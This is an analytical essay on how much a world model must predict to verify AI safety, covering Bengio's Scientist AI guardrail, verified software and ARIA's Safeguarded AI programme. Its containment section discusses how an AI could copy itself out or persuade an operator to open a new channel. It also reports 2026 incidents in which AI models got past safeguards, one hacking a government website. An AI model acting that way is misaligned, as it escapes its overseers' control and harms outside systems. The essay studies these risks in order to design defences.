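Another difference is that a chess move has the same effect whatever the player's reason for making it, while a building's records reflect people's reasons for their decisions. Suppose again that half the flats have valves that stick, which raises the weekly risk of a scald at the high setting from 0.001 to 0.05. If the caretaker has used this setting only in the other flats, the records will show a risk of 0.001. If the AI then uses it in every flat, the average risk will be 0.0255, about 25 times the recorded risk.

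*What Today's "World Models" Can and Cannot Tell Us About Safety* (Zou, 2026) stresses the difference between predicting what usually happens and predicting what would happen if someone deliberately changed the conditions. A model trained only on settings and scalds fails because it leaves out an intermediate variable, the condition of the valve, even though its data about scalds are perfectly accurate. The owners could correct the model by including that variable or by testing settings at random, which might be dangerous.

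### A predictor without goals

Yoshua Bengio, who co-wrote the 2024 paper, has since taken a different approach to predicting harm. He founded LawZero, a non-profit in Montreal, to build what he calls a Scientist AI. In *The Scientist AI*, Fornasiere, Richardson and colleagues (2026) aim for a model of the causes of everything people observe, from moving particles to human behaviour. Such a model would give up the savings described in the restriction claim. They ask how people could trust a model that predicts nearly everything, rather than how little a model can predict.

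The main component is an estimator that gives the probability of any statement in ordinary language. A guardrail could use it to estimate the probability that an action will harm people, and block the action if that probability is too high. Nobody has to label examples of each kind of harm. In the recorded talk *Disentangling Agency & Predictive Power Without Solving ELK*, Bengio hopes that the estimator will generalise to variables it has never seen by using the meaning of the words that describe them, much as language models already do.

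The training data need a special format because much of what people write is false. LawZero's researchers would record a statement as fact only if they were sure of it, and would otherwise record who made it. In the boiler example, "nobody was scalded in flat 12" would become "the tenant of flat 12 wrote that nobody was scalded". The estimator can then treat a scald as one possible cause of what the tenant wrote, or didn't write, which addresses the confusion between scalds and complaints. But few statements are certain enough to count as facts, so Bengio also wants the model to judge, for each uncertain claim, whether its truth helps explain why someone made it.

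Bengio says this doesn't solve the problem of eliciting latent knowledge. In his account, the predictor can answer "true", "false" or "unknown", and it might answer "unknown" even when it has the information to do better. He claims that people can trust it when it confidently answers "true" or "false". If it doesn't confidently rule out harm, the guardrail blocks the action.

Future harm is rarely certain or ruled out, so the guardrail has to use probabilities. "The water will scald someone next year" is neither certainly true nor certainly false today, but "the probability of a scald next year is below one in a million" is definitely either true or false, given the evidence and the assumptions the calculation starts from. Bengio can therefore apply the same argument to the second statement.

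This trick doesn't create evidence. Suppose we know only that 10,000 years of use, added up over many flats, produced no scalds, and we start by treating every possible level of risk as equally likely. The probability of a scald in the next year is then 1/10,002, about a hundred times the owners' limit. An ideal estimator would have to report this figure and block the action, unless it also had evidence about valves, water and skin.

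The guarantee of honesty also holds only in the limit of infinite data and computation. Bengio doesn't say how close a real system would come. When an audience member asked what might be difficult, he said the meanings of the model's variables could drift away from the meanings of the words. He has arguments that this shouldn't happen but can't completely rule it out. He suggests testing whether the model uses words as an ordinary language model does.

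People also need to know that the estimator isn't pursuing goals of its own. Bengio argues that systems with effective goals are extremely rare among all possible predictors. He estimates that winning a game of Go takes about 100 good moves in a row and that perhaps one move in 100 is good, so a random player would win with probability 10⁻²⁰⁰. But rarity alone doesn't show that a trained predictor will lack goals. Training produces excellent Go players despite those odds because it rewards winning.

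Bengio and his colleagues therefore also try to remove any reward for influencing the world, by training the estimator without feedback about the consequences of its predictions. This is difficult when a prediction affects its own accuracy. If the estimator warns of a scald, the caretaker may turn the boiler down, and the warning will look wrong. The researchers would instead ask how likely a scald would be if the estimator gave each of several different answers. Fornasiere and colleagues acknowledge that nobody yet knows how to ensure that the answers to such questions are accurate.

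Their design also includes a generator, which proposes explanations as causes and effects that people can read. The generator doesn't have to be trustworthy, because the estimator checks what it proposes. For a scald, an explanation might mention the valve, the child and the phone call. The design includes these intermediate variables on purpose, to make the forecast easier to inspect.

Fornasiere and colleagues say they are testing the components step by step. They and Bengio present a design and arguments for it, but do not yet present evidence that a predictor of this kind gives reliable estimates of harm. Bengio also says that developers would have to design the AI agents not to exploit weaknesses in the guardrail.

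One question Bengio and his colleagues want the Scientist AI to answer is whether running a piece of source code would create a security risk. This is Greenblatt's zero-day problem. Answering "unknown" doesn't solve it, because a guardrail that blocks every doubtful program will block harmless ones too. To approve useful code, the predictor must tell safe programs from dangerous ones, so for this task Bengio's approach needs a highly capable model, as Greenblatt argues.

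## For which tasks does the restriction save work?

Telling safe software from software with a hidden flaw is one of the hardest tasks proposed for a world model. The people in this dispute have also discussed much easier tasks. The table compares six tasks, each with a simple specification that an owner might want.

| Task | Safety variable | Main intermediate variables | What the model can leave out | What the builders must assume |
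|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cryptographic protocol | Whether an eavesdropper learns the message | Keys, messages sent, the attacker's computing power | Who the attacker is and what the message is about | Keys stay secret, and certain mathematical problems are hard |
| Bridge in an earthquake | Whether the bridge collapses | Ground movement, soil, strength of the piers | What caused the earthquake, who is crossing and why | A limit on the shaking, sound materials, regular maintenance |
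| AI that must never copy itself or use an outside channel | Whether data leave by an unapproved route | Software, hardware, connections, people with access | Most of the AI's reasoning and most of the outside world | The list of routes is complete, and the equipment works as described |
| Drug checked against a model of the body | Whether a dose injures a patient | Absorption, breakdown products, organs, other medicines | Nearly everything outside the body | The model covers every relevant mechanism and kind of patient |
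| Robot factory | Whether the factory or its products injure anyone | Machines, workers, product designs, customers | Much of the outside world, if only injuries on site count | Limits on what the factory makes and how people use it |
| Chatbot's advice | Whether someone who follows it comes to harm | The reader's health, money, beliefs and relationships | Little that anyone can identify in advance | A definition of harm and an account of how people respond |

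### Protocols and bridges

Cryptographers can sometimes leave out almost everything except the message and the key. In a method called the one-time pad, the sender has a message m of n bits and a random key k of the same length, and adds them bit by bit:

c = m + k (mod 2)

An eavesdropper sees only the result, c. Every key is equally likely, so for every possible message,

P(c | m) = 1/2ⁿ

This probability doesn't depend on m, so c contains no information about the message beyond its length. The proof holds for any eavesdropper, however fast her computer. It comes close to the highest level on Dalrymple and colleagues' scale of world models, where engineers need no model because the specification holds in every possible world.

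The proof assumes that the key is secret and that the sender uses it only once. If the sender uses it for two messages, the eavesdropper can add the two encrypted messages, which cancels the key and leaves the sum of the originals. The proof can't be used to predict whether a tired clerk will reuse a key, because that depends on human behavior. Most everyday protocols have much shorter keys, so they also rely on the assumption that some mathematical problem is too hard for the attacker.

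A bridge is a physical object in a complicated world, but an earthquake affects it mainly by moving the ground under its foundations. Once engineers know how the ground moves, the location of the fault tells them nothing more about those forces. For a simple bridge whose deck sways as a single mass, the greatest sideways force is

F = M × S

where M is the mass of the deck and S is the greatest acceleration that the shaking gives it. If the deck weighs 2,000 tonnes and S is 5 metres per second squared, the force is 10 million newtons. Piers that can withstand 12 million will hold. If S turns out to be 7, the force is 14 million newtons and they may not.

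The bridge's model therefore needs one number from seismology, but that number may be very hard to get. The restriction leaves the earthquake's causes out of the calculation, though someone still has to study earthquakes to get it.

Dalrymple and colleagues point out that about a quarter of the bridges built in the 1870s collapsed within the decade, and that deeper theoretical understanding later reduced the failure rate to less than 0.4% per decade. These figures show that engineers can make bridges much safer without predicting everything around them, though they aren't specific to earthquakes. Still, 0.4% per decade is about one in 2,500 per year, or 400 times the risk that the boiler's owners accept.

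### Keeping an AI on its own machine

Skalse's examples of specifications that need only a sparse model include forbidding an AI to copy itself to an external computer and forbidding it to communicate outside a trusted channel. If everything leaving the machine must go through one cable, the model needs to cover the machine and the cable but not the rest of the internet.

A limit on the cable's speed can even rule out some kinds of copying without anyone reading what the AI sends. Suppose the AI has a billion parameters of two bytes each, so a full copy is two billion bytes. At 1,000 bytes per second, sending it would take about 23 days. If engineers disconnect the cable for good after one day, the AI can't have sent a complete copy unless it compressed itself more than twentyfold.

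This bound doesn't cover short messages. A few sentences might persuade an operator to connect a second cable, so the engineers have to either model the operator or make sure that no operator can connect one. They also have to know that there isn't already a second cable.

Events in 2026 showed that an AI can reach outside systems despite its developers' safeguards. The Straits Times' *Britain pledges more funding to guard against AI risks* reports that OpenAI and Anthropic models were involved in security incidents during testing. In September it also emerged that an OpenAI model had got past safeguards during training and hacked an Australian government website for health statistics.

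These incidents show that engineers can't assume an AI is isolated, even at a leading company. None of them tested a formal proof, so they aren't evidence that verification fails. But if a world model had included the statement "this AI cannot reach outside systems", a verifier could have given a logically valid proof that the AI would never attack the Australian website, and the attack would still have happened. So the hard part of this task is checking that the list of routes is complete, which takes detailed knowledge of the equipment but hardly any knowledge of the wider world.

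Ammann's *Safeguarded AI* (2026) cites HACMS, a programme run by the American defence research agency DARPA, which put formally verified components such as the seL4 microkernel into real systems, including a manned helicopter. They withstood sustained attack by a red team, a group that tries to break into a system to test it. A proof about a microkernel concerns what its code does, so it can leave out the weather, the flight path and the pilot's intentions. Because it leaves these out, it can't show that the helicopter will land safely.

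Like any proof about software, it also assumes that the hardware carries out instructions as described. But Dalrymple and colleagues note that attackers have broken into some formally verified systems by exploiting physical properties of the hardware. They suggest extending the proofs to cover the sensors, memory and processors, which would replace the hardware assumption with a larger model.

### One machine, two specifications

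How much a model has to cover can depend more on the specification than on the machine. Bloomfield and Rushby (2024), in *Models are Central to AI Assurance*, discuss automatic emergency braking, which needs only a simple sensor, such as radar, and a model of how vehicles move. They consider strong assurance feasible if engineers limit the claim to a narrow set of conditions, for example forward collisions on highways at less than 80 miles per hour.

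The central calculation is short. A car travelling at speed v that slows at a constant rate a needs a distance of

v² / 2a

to stop. At 80 miles per hour, which is about 36 metres per second, a car that slows by 7 metres per second every second needs about 91 metres once the brakes are fully on. If the road is wet and the rate is only 4, it needs about 160 metres. So the model needs the car's speed, the distance to the obstacle and a safe estimate of the road's grip, but it doesn't need to know what the obstacle is.

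This omission can cause accidents. In Bloomfield and Rushby's example, a self-driving car recognises a cardboard box and prepares to drive over it, but the emergency system detects only an obstruction and slams on the brakes. The car behind may then run into it. They suggest adding an intermediate system that would have changed lanes earlier, just in case. But that system has to learn its own model of the road, so engineers can't give it the same assurance.

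A broader specification for the same car, such as lawful and appropriate driving in general, needs a much larger model. Dalrymple and colleagues list the other road users, the weather, the time of day, and people's preferences and objectives as things to model.

They also give two specifications for the same type of machine, which makes DNA. The first requires that the machine can never produce certain pathogens. If the owners have a list of forbidden sequences, the verifier only has to show that the machine correctly compares each order with the list, which requires no knowledge of biology. Biologists still have to write the list. The second specification requires the machine to reject any sequence that could help someone produce a pathogen or a toxic substance. For this, the verifier needs a model of how molecular structure relates to disease.

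### A drug and the body

The model of the human body that Skalse describes, which would let a verifier prove whether a chemical is harmful to ingest, doesn't exist yet. He said that even if it did, it would take too much computation to use at scale with current tools. The AI that designs the drugs could know many things that the model doesn't cover.

A predictor can leave out nearly everything outside the body, but the mediation objection is much stronger inside it. The liver can turn a drug into something toxic to the heart, and another medicine may change how the liver behaves. With 1,000 other medicines in use, a patient might be taking any of 499,500 pairs of them. A cautious specification could forbid patients to combine the drug with any other medicine, but many of the people who need it may already be taking one.

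The builders also can't derive the model from physics alone. Dalrymple and colleagues acknowledge that even a perfect physical theory wouldn't show whether a molecule is toxic, because toxicity depends on what human cells contain, which people have to learn by observation. The computation would also be enormous. In a discussion of Dalrymple's 2023 plan, a commenter with years of experience in quantum chemistry said that simulating a cube one nanometre across can take days on hundreds of processor cores. A cube ten micrometres across, roughly the size of a human cell, contains a trillion such cubes. A practical model of the body would have to work at a coarser scale, and its builders would need evidence that it leaves out nothing important.

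Some harm from drugs also happens outside the body. If a sedative makes a patient drowsy and he crashes his car, the body model might predict the drowsiness, but not the crash. The owners could count drowsiness as harm. Then they wouldn't have to model roads, but they would also reject sleeping pills. Or they could approve the drug on the assumption that patients who take it don't drive.

A model that is good enough for one of these specifications may be useless for another. Stanford Law School's *World Models and the Validity of the Learned Environment* proposes a similar rule for oversight, that whoever deploys an AI system should validate its world model for the use they intend.

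### A factory and its products

A reviewer gave the robot factory as an example of something AI would have to run safely to be useful. If the specification covers only workers on the factory floor, existing methods can solve much of the problem. Suppose a fence surrounds each robot arm, and opening the gate makes the arm stop within half a second. Someone who walks in at 1.6 metres per second covers 0.8 metres in that time. If the arm can't reach within 0.8 metres of the gate, it can't hit her before it stops. The model can leave out why she opened the gate and what the arm was making.

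It does need a limit on how fast she moves, because she would get further at a run. It also has to cover anything the arm might drop or throw over the fence.

Modelling the factory's products is a much bigger problem. If it makes household robots and the specification covers injuries in customers' homes, the model has to include the homes where the robots are used. Dalrymple and colleagues outline a world model for household robots that includes the layouts of different homes, the tasks the robots might do and the constraints on their behaviour. They present this as a sketch of the problem rather than something anyone has built.

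The owners could shrink the model again by letting the factory make only one approved product. Engineers would test the design once, and the verifier would check that each robot matches it. But an AI that may only copy an approved design would not design a superhumanly efficient factory or new objects for people to manufacture, which are the tasks the reviewer asked about.

### Advice and influence

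Dalrymple and colleagues largely concede the critics' point for a chatbot that must never give harmful advice. They write that a robust specification would require "a very detailed world model", because whether advice is harmful can depend on many facts in complicated ways. For instance, "take an aspirin" is good advice for many people with a headache, but it could be dangerous for someone who takes a blood thinner. Whether advice to leave a job or confront a relative is harmful depends on what employers and relatives will do next.

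An alternative is to require that the AI never give advice it believes to be harmful. The verifier would then need a model of the AI's beliefs rather than of the reader's life, but nobody has a reliable way to extract beliefs from a black-box model. An AI could also give bad advice that it believes is good. People disagree about what counts as harm, and an AI that strongly optimizes for an imperfect measure of it may find advice that scores well and still hurts someone.

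Even a perfect forecast of someone's beliefs next year doesn't settle which changes to them are acceptable. In an online discussion of the paper, a critic asked for a specification that would allow an AI to change his ideas radically but not to drive him insane. He thought that writing one wouldn't be significantly easier than specifying human values in full.

A defender largely agreed about chatbots. He said that until someone solves that larger problem, AI systems of human ability or above should influence people's minds only through the results of achieving goals agreed in advance. General-purpose chatbots at that level would have to wait until then. He added that large economic gains don't require giving people direct access to such systems. The critic was not reassured, because a malicious system could still manipulate people indirectly, for example through the designs it produces.

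So the two sides disagree less about how much a model would have to predict to give advice than about whether the programme can do without that task. If it can, the concession does little to weaken its defenders' case, but giving advice is one of the main things people use AI for.

### Does a restricted model beat ordinary tools?

The restriction clearly saves work for protocols, bridges and emergency brakes, but engineers already check these without a new kind of world model. Greenblatt judges a world model's usefulness by whether it would allow any interesting check that ordinary tools don't. By that standard, none of the three counts as a success for the programme.

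He meant his thought experiment about a fully understandable GPT-3 to show that a weak model would fail this test. He added that anyone who wanted GPT-3's abilities could simply train GPT-3 to do the task.

Skalse agreed that such a model wouldn't help much with safety proofs, which he thought need narrow but deep knowledge. He did think it would teach people a lot about how to build intelligent systems.

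The braking formula shows he is right about this. It can't write a sentence, but it supports a guarantee that GPT-3 can't, because it is reliable about the one thing that matters. The failure to build an understandable GPT-3 is therefore weak evidence about narrow models. But Greenblatt had already allowed for models with very different abilities, and his challenge was to name a new one that would work. Skalse proposed the model of the body. It would meet the challenge if someone built it, but nobody has yet, and it may need so much detail that building it is as hard as building a very capable AI for biology. Even then, it could leave out politics, software and bridges.

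The test can also be unfair. Any method that works for long enough becomes an ordinary tool, as the theory behind modern bridges did. If critics then stop counting it as a success, the programme can never succeed. It would be fairer to ask which new checks on AI systems become possible.

For AI agents with a narrow job, very simple checks may often be enough. *Don't Make Models Guess Security and Safety* (2026) examines symbolic guardrails, which are explicit rules that a program enforces on an agent's actions. For example, a rule might stop a shop's agent from refunding more than the customer paid. Most existing benchmarks don't state any safety or security requirements that a program could verify. Where they do, simple rules can enforce many of them without making the agents less useful. Other requirements still need a model's judgement.

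This supports Skalse's view that many specifications need very little prediction. It also supports Greenblatt's view that conventional methods can handle those specifications, since a limit on refunds doesn't require a world model of any sophistication.

Proofs that take less work could also pass the test. Engineers already know how to verify a microkernel, but according to Ammann, the effort has historically scaled poorly with the size of the system. If AI did most of the work, people could verify software that now takes too much work to check, using the same kind of model as before. This would improve safety without requiring the model to be smart, but it wouldn't help resolve the dispute about drugs, factories and advice.

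### The Safeguarded AI programme

The UK government's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA) is now funding work in the hope that proofs will become easier to produce. Dalrymple launched its £59 million programme, *Safeguarded AI*, and Ammann now directs it. One of the programme's original aims was to use AI in physical systems, such as energy networks, with numerical safety guarantees. That would have tested the restriction claim on tasks between the easy and the ambitious ones.

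The programme has since moved towards software. It cancelled an £18 million plan for machine-learning research and put the money into tools for modelling and proof. ARIA (2025) explained that these tools, originally meant for controlling physical systems, would now also be used to verify software and hardware. ARIA later dropped a planned second funding round for physical applications, but existing projects will run to completion. In one of these, on pharmaceutical supply chains, researchers have interviewed more than 80 people in the industry and built mathematical models of its processes.

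Ammann says the programme changed direction because AI has advanced faster than expected and a timely international agreement to put powerful AI behind verifiers has become less likely. The change therefore isn't evidence that the physical models failed, but it does move the programme towards tasks where critics already accept that formal methods work.

Ammann's list of systems the programme would like to model is still long. It includes cryptographic libraries, processors, medical devices, power grids and robots that work around people, but not chatbots that give advice. In fields such as climate, epidemics and the economy, she does not aim to certify an AI that acts on its own, and she suggests that it may be necessary to verify that a model is consistent rather than correct. A consistent model can still be wrong about next year's epidemic, so this is a much weaker guarantee than the one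 the 2024 paper describes.

ARIA has also funded 22 theory teams to develop, among other things, sound over-approximations for a wide range of applications. One team is applying computational mechanics, the theory behind causal states, to world models. The 2026 thesis sets out plans and reports no results of its own, and ARIA's list of theory projects describes aims rather than findings, so neither shows how detailed a world model had to be for any real task. Even a supporter of Dalrymple's 2023 plan, reviewing it about two years later, said his main concern was the complete lack of prototypes.

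The programme's current call for cybersecurity projects could produce more direct evidence. ARIA is asking teams to build security-critical software with machine-checked proofs, and to state their assumptions and the kinds of attack they considered. The teams will work in eight-week cycles, and a separate red team will attack each verified system. If the red team breaks in despite a correct proof, it will have found a false assumption or a harm that the specification didn't cover.
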